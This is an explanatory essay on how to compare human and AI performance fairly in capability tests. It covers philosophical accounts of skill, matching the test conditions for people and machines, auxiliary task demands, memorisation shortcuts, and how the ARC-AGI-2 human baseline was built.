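Philosophers often reserve "skill" for something more demanding than ability. Most people can see what is in front of them, but a radiologist who spots tumours in X-rays is using a skill. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) says that skills are specific to a task, that people can learn them, and that people have some cognitive control over their use. He follows the philosopher Pavese, who counts skills as abilities that people can learn and master, and that typically show in intentional actions. Stuart leaves open whether skills are a kind of ability or something separate.

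Pavese distinguishes knowing how to do something from being skilled at it. Someone who has taken a few swimming lessons, for example, knows how to swim but isn't skilled at it. The philosopher Bengson connects skilled action with an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next. Stuart objects that people often master a method before anyone can state it, and cites Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists. If he is right, an evaluator shouldn't conclude that a model lacks a skill just because it explains its method badly.

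Some of these features would be fairly easy to test in a model. Kenny's darts player has no control over where his dart lands, so he can't miss on purpose by exactly five centimetres. An evaluator could test a model's control by asking for a program that passes every test, and then for one that fails a single named test and passes the rest. A model that produces working programs only by chance would rarely succeed at the second task. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, since the model might have been trained not to make deliberate errors.

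An evaluator can also test, at least in part, whether knowledge guides the model's attempts. She could ask the model before each attempt how likely it is to succeed. If it passes about 90 of the 100 tasks for which it predicts 90%, and about 20 of the 100 for which it predicts 20%, its predictions carry information about its own chances. She could also tell the model that a relevant fact has changed, for example that a certain software library no longer works, and check whether it adjusts its plan to fit.

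All language models learn in the sense that training changes their parameters, but Stuart means deliberate practice. The nearest equivalent is probably an agent that chooses its own exercises and then does better on new tasks. His criteria for a well-developed skill are easier to apply because evaluators can measure all of them. A skill is more developed if it still works after more changes in the environment, or if it produces more successes or better ones.

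Responsibility is much harder to test. For Stuart, people deserve credit for a skill only if they were to some extent aware of what they were doing and in control of it. He adopts what he calls the majority view in the philosophy of AI, that current and near-future systems don't meet these conditions. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's structure without being aware of what a protein is. He grants that this view is controversial. More test results wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what awareness and intention are. A buyer can usually ignore the question, since she needs a system that works reliably and does what she asks.

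### Matching the conditions

A person and a machine may also get different results because they took the test under different conditions. Firestone compares the problem to research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, which suggests that they do know something and merely have poor control of their hands. He proposes that researchers match or accommodate such constraints before they infer a difference in competence. His examples come from image classifiers built before 2020:

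- **Giving the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a classifier label it a dog, though people see no change. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. The altered cats looked more like dogs to people too, and people who saw them briefly often made the same mistake.
- **Giving people the machine's limits.** Some classifiers label patterns of visual noise as, say, a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
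- **Choosing suitable material for each.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Machines' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but experiments on people had determined which patches to use. Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing machines instead, and the machines' accuracy collapsed too.

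Testing people and machines under matched conditions doesn't always remove the difference in performance. Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers to classify two shapes as the same or different, and all of them did little better than chance at a task people find trivial. Firestone finds that none of the explanations he considers accounts for this gap, which makes it better evidence of a real difference in ability.

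People and machines also need to be scored by the same rule. In a test of visual reasoning with the same kind of shapes, a person passed by making seven correct decisions in a row, while researchers scored machines by their accuracy. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) points out that the two percentages aren't directly comparable, and converts machine accuracy into the chance of passing the human test. Over 35 images, a machine with 90% accuracy would get seven in a row about 99% of the time, and random guessing would do so 11% of the time. If 99% of people pass and the machine scores 90%, people seem to be ahead, although they may be no more accurate than the machine.

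Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced (as recounted in Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*).

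The examples may have taught the models something, not just shown them what to do. But the people's training may have taught them something too, so Lampinen's comparison is still fairer than the original one. It shows how models and people perform after some preparation, but not how well either would do without it.

More recent tests build in some of this matching. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models received the same instructions and the same list of possible actions, and that each person had one attempt at each game. People and models therefore get the same information, but they may still receive it in different forms, one of which may be easier to use.

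### When a failure may not count

Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily question a model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack it.

A test can demand something besides the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Models may also fail because they have too few tokens for reasoning. Memorised answers may also interfere, as researchers found in small networks that had developed a general method for modular addition (adding as on a clock face) but still did badly on new sums.

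People can often dispute whether a demand is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap between people and models. But one could answer that working with an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy.

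Such replies are risky because anyone can think of an excuse for any failure. An evaluator can check an excuse by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. If the model solves the shuffled puzzles once it has a tool that counts letters, counting was probably the obstacle. If it still fails, trouble with counting no longer excuses the failure, and anyone who proposes another excuse should test it the same way.

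Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. They judge competence mainly by how widely the method works, so a model with a strange but general way of adding can add, while one that relies on a giant table of memorised sums can't.

### Tests that depend on how people learn

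Fairness to machines can go too far, however, because a test that works well for people may be much easier for a model to pass without the relevant ability. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, by relying on memorised answers or shortcuts. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds that a model can sometimes work out an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

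Exams for people rely on limits that models don't share. A student can't memorise the answers to millions of possible questions, so a modest sample is enough to show whether she has learned the subject. Exams also rely on abilities that usually go together in people. Suppose 90% of people who pass a written medical exam can also take a good history from a patient, because medical schools teach both. We can't apply that figure to a model that passes the same exam, because it describes medical school graduates.

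Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates the distance as half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. It scores only 76% because it ignores air resistance. If the table contains only whole numbers of seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for a fall of 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 31 metres. An evaluator who wants to know which program will handle new questions should therefore prefer EQUATION, despite its lower score. A customer whose questions are all in the table would be better off with LOOK-UP.

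### The human score on ARC-AGI-2

Human baselines can also be misleading. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers have examined machines' scores much more sceptically than the human scores they are compared with, and warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. The benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows how this can happen.

Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept a task only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

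People "solved 100%" of the final tasks in the sense that every task was solved by someone, not that any one person solved them all. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%. That is consistent with the 100% figure, because if each of nine people has an independent 60% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will solve it 99.6% of the time.

The result was exactly 100% because the selection rule dropped every task that fewer than two people solved. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts more than 300 dropped tasks and adds that some very hard tasks will have met the rule by chance. A task that only one person in nine would solve has about a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of nine people.

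The human average depends on which tasks and attempts it covers. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from rejected tasks. Their figures for the final benchmark are 66% by test grid and 75% by task. The LessWrong post suggests that easier training tasks may raise the 75% figure. It estimates 53% or less for the 120 semi-private tasks, because about 4.8 people solved each one on average.

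The earlier ARC-AGI-1 had a different kind of baseline. Two people attempted its private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that together they solved every task. Each of these human figures should be compared with a different model figure.

| Human figure | What it measures | Comparable figure for models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks that at least two of about nine people solved | Tasks that at least two of about nine different models solve |
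| 60% on ARC-AGI-2 | The average test-taker's score | One model's score, or the average of several models |
| 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1 | Two individuals' scores on the whole set | One model's score on the same set |

Even the comparison in the first row would favour people, because the test designers used this rule to choose the tasks and applied it only to people. Giving one model nine attempts is more like having one person try nine times, forgetting each attempt before the next, than like testing nine people, who bring different ideas.

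According to the LessWrong post, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Because this is one model's score, it should be compared with one person's score rather than the panel's 100%. Deep Think scored well above the average test-taker. It is unclear whether it outscored the best test-takers, since the post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks.

ARC Prize (2025) allows people and models two attempts per task, but remembering the first attempt can still be an advantage. Suppose a task has two equally plausible answers and only one counts as correct. A person who remembers her first answer can give the other one next, so she is certain to succeed. A model that starts each attempt afresh and picks each answer half the time succeeds only 75% of the time.

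Human averages also depend on incentives. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on ARC-AGI-1, cautions that its averages reflect the typical performance of internet workers at a given rate of pay, and that different pay or time pressure might have changed them. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, participants had 90 minutes and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each task they solved. Anyone trying to earn the most money would have skipped the hardest tasks, so the average may understate what the same people could have solved if they had kept trying.
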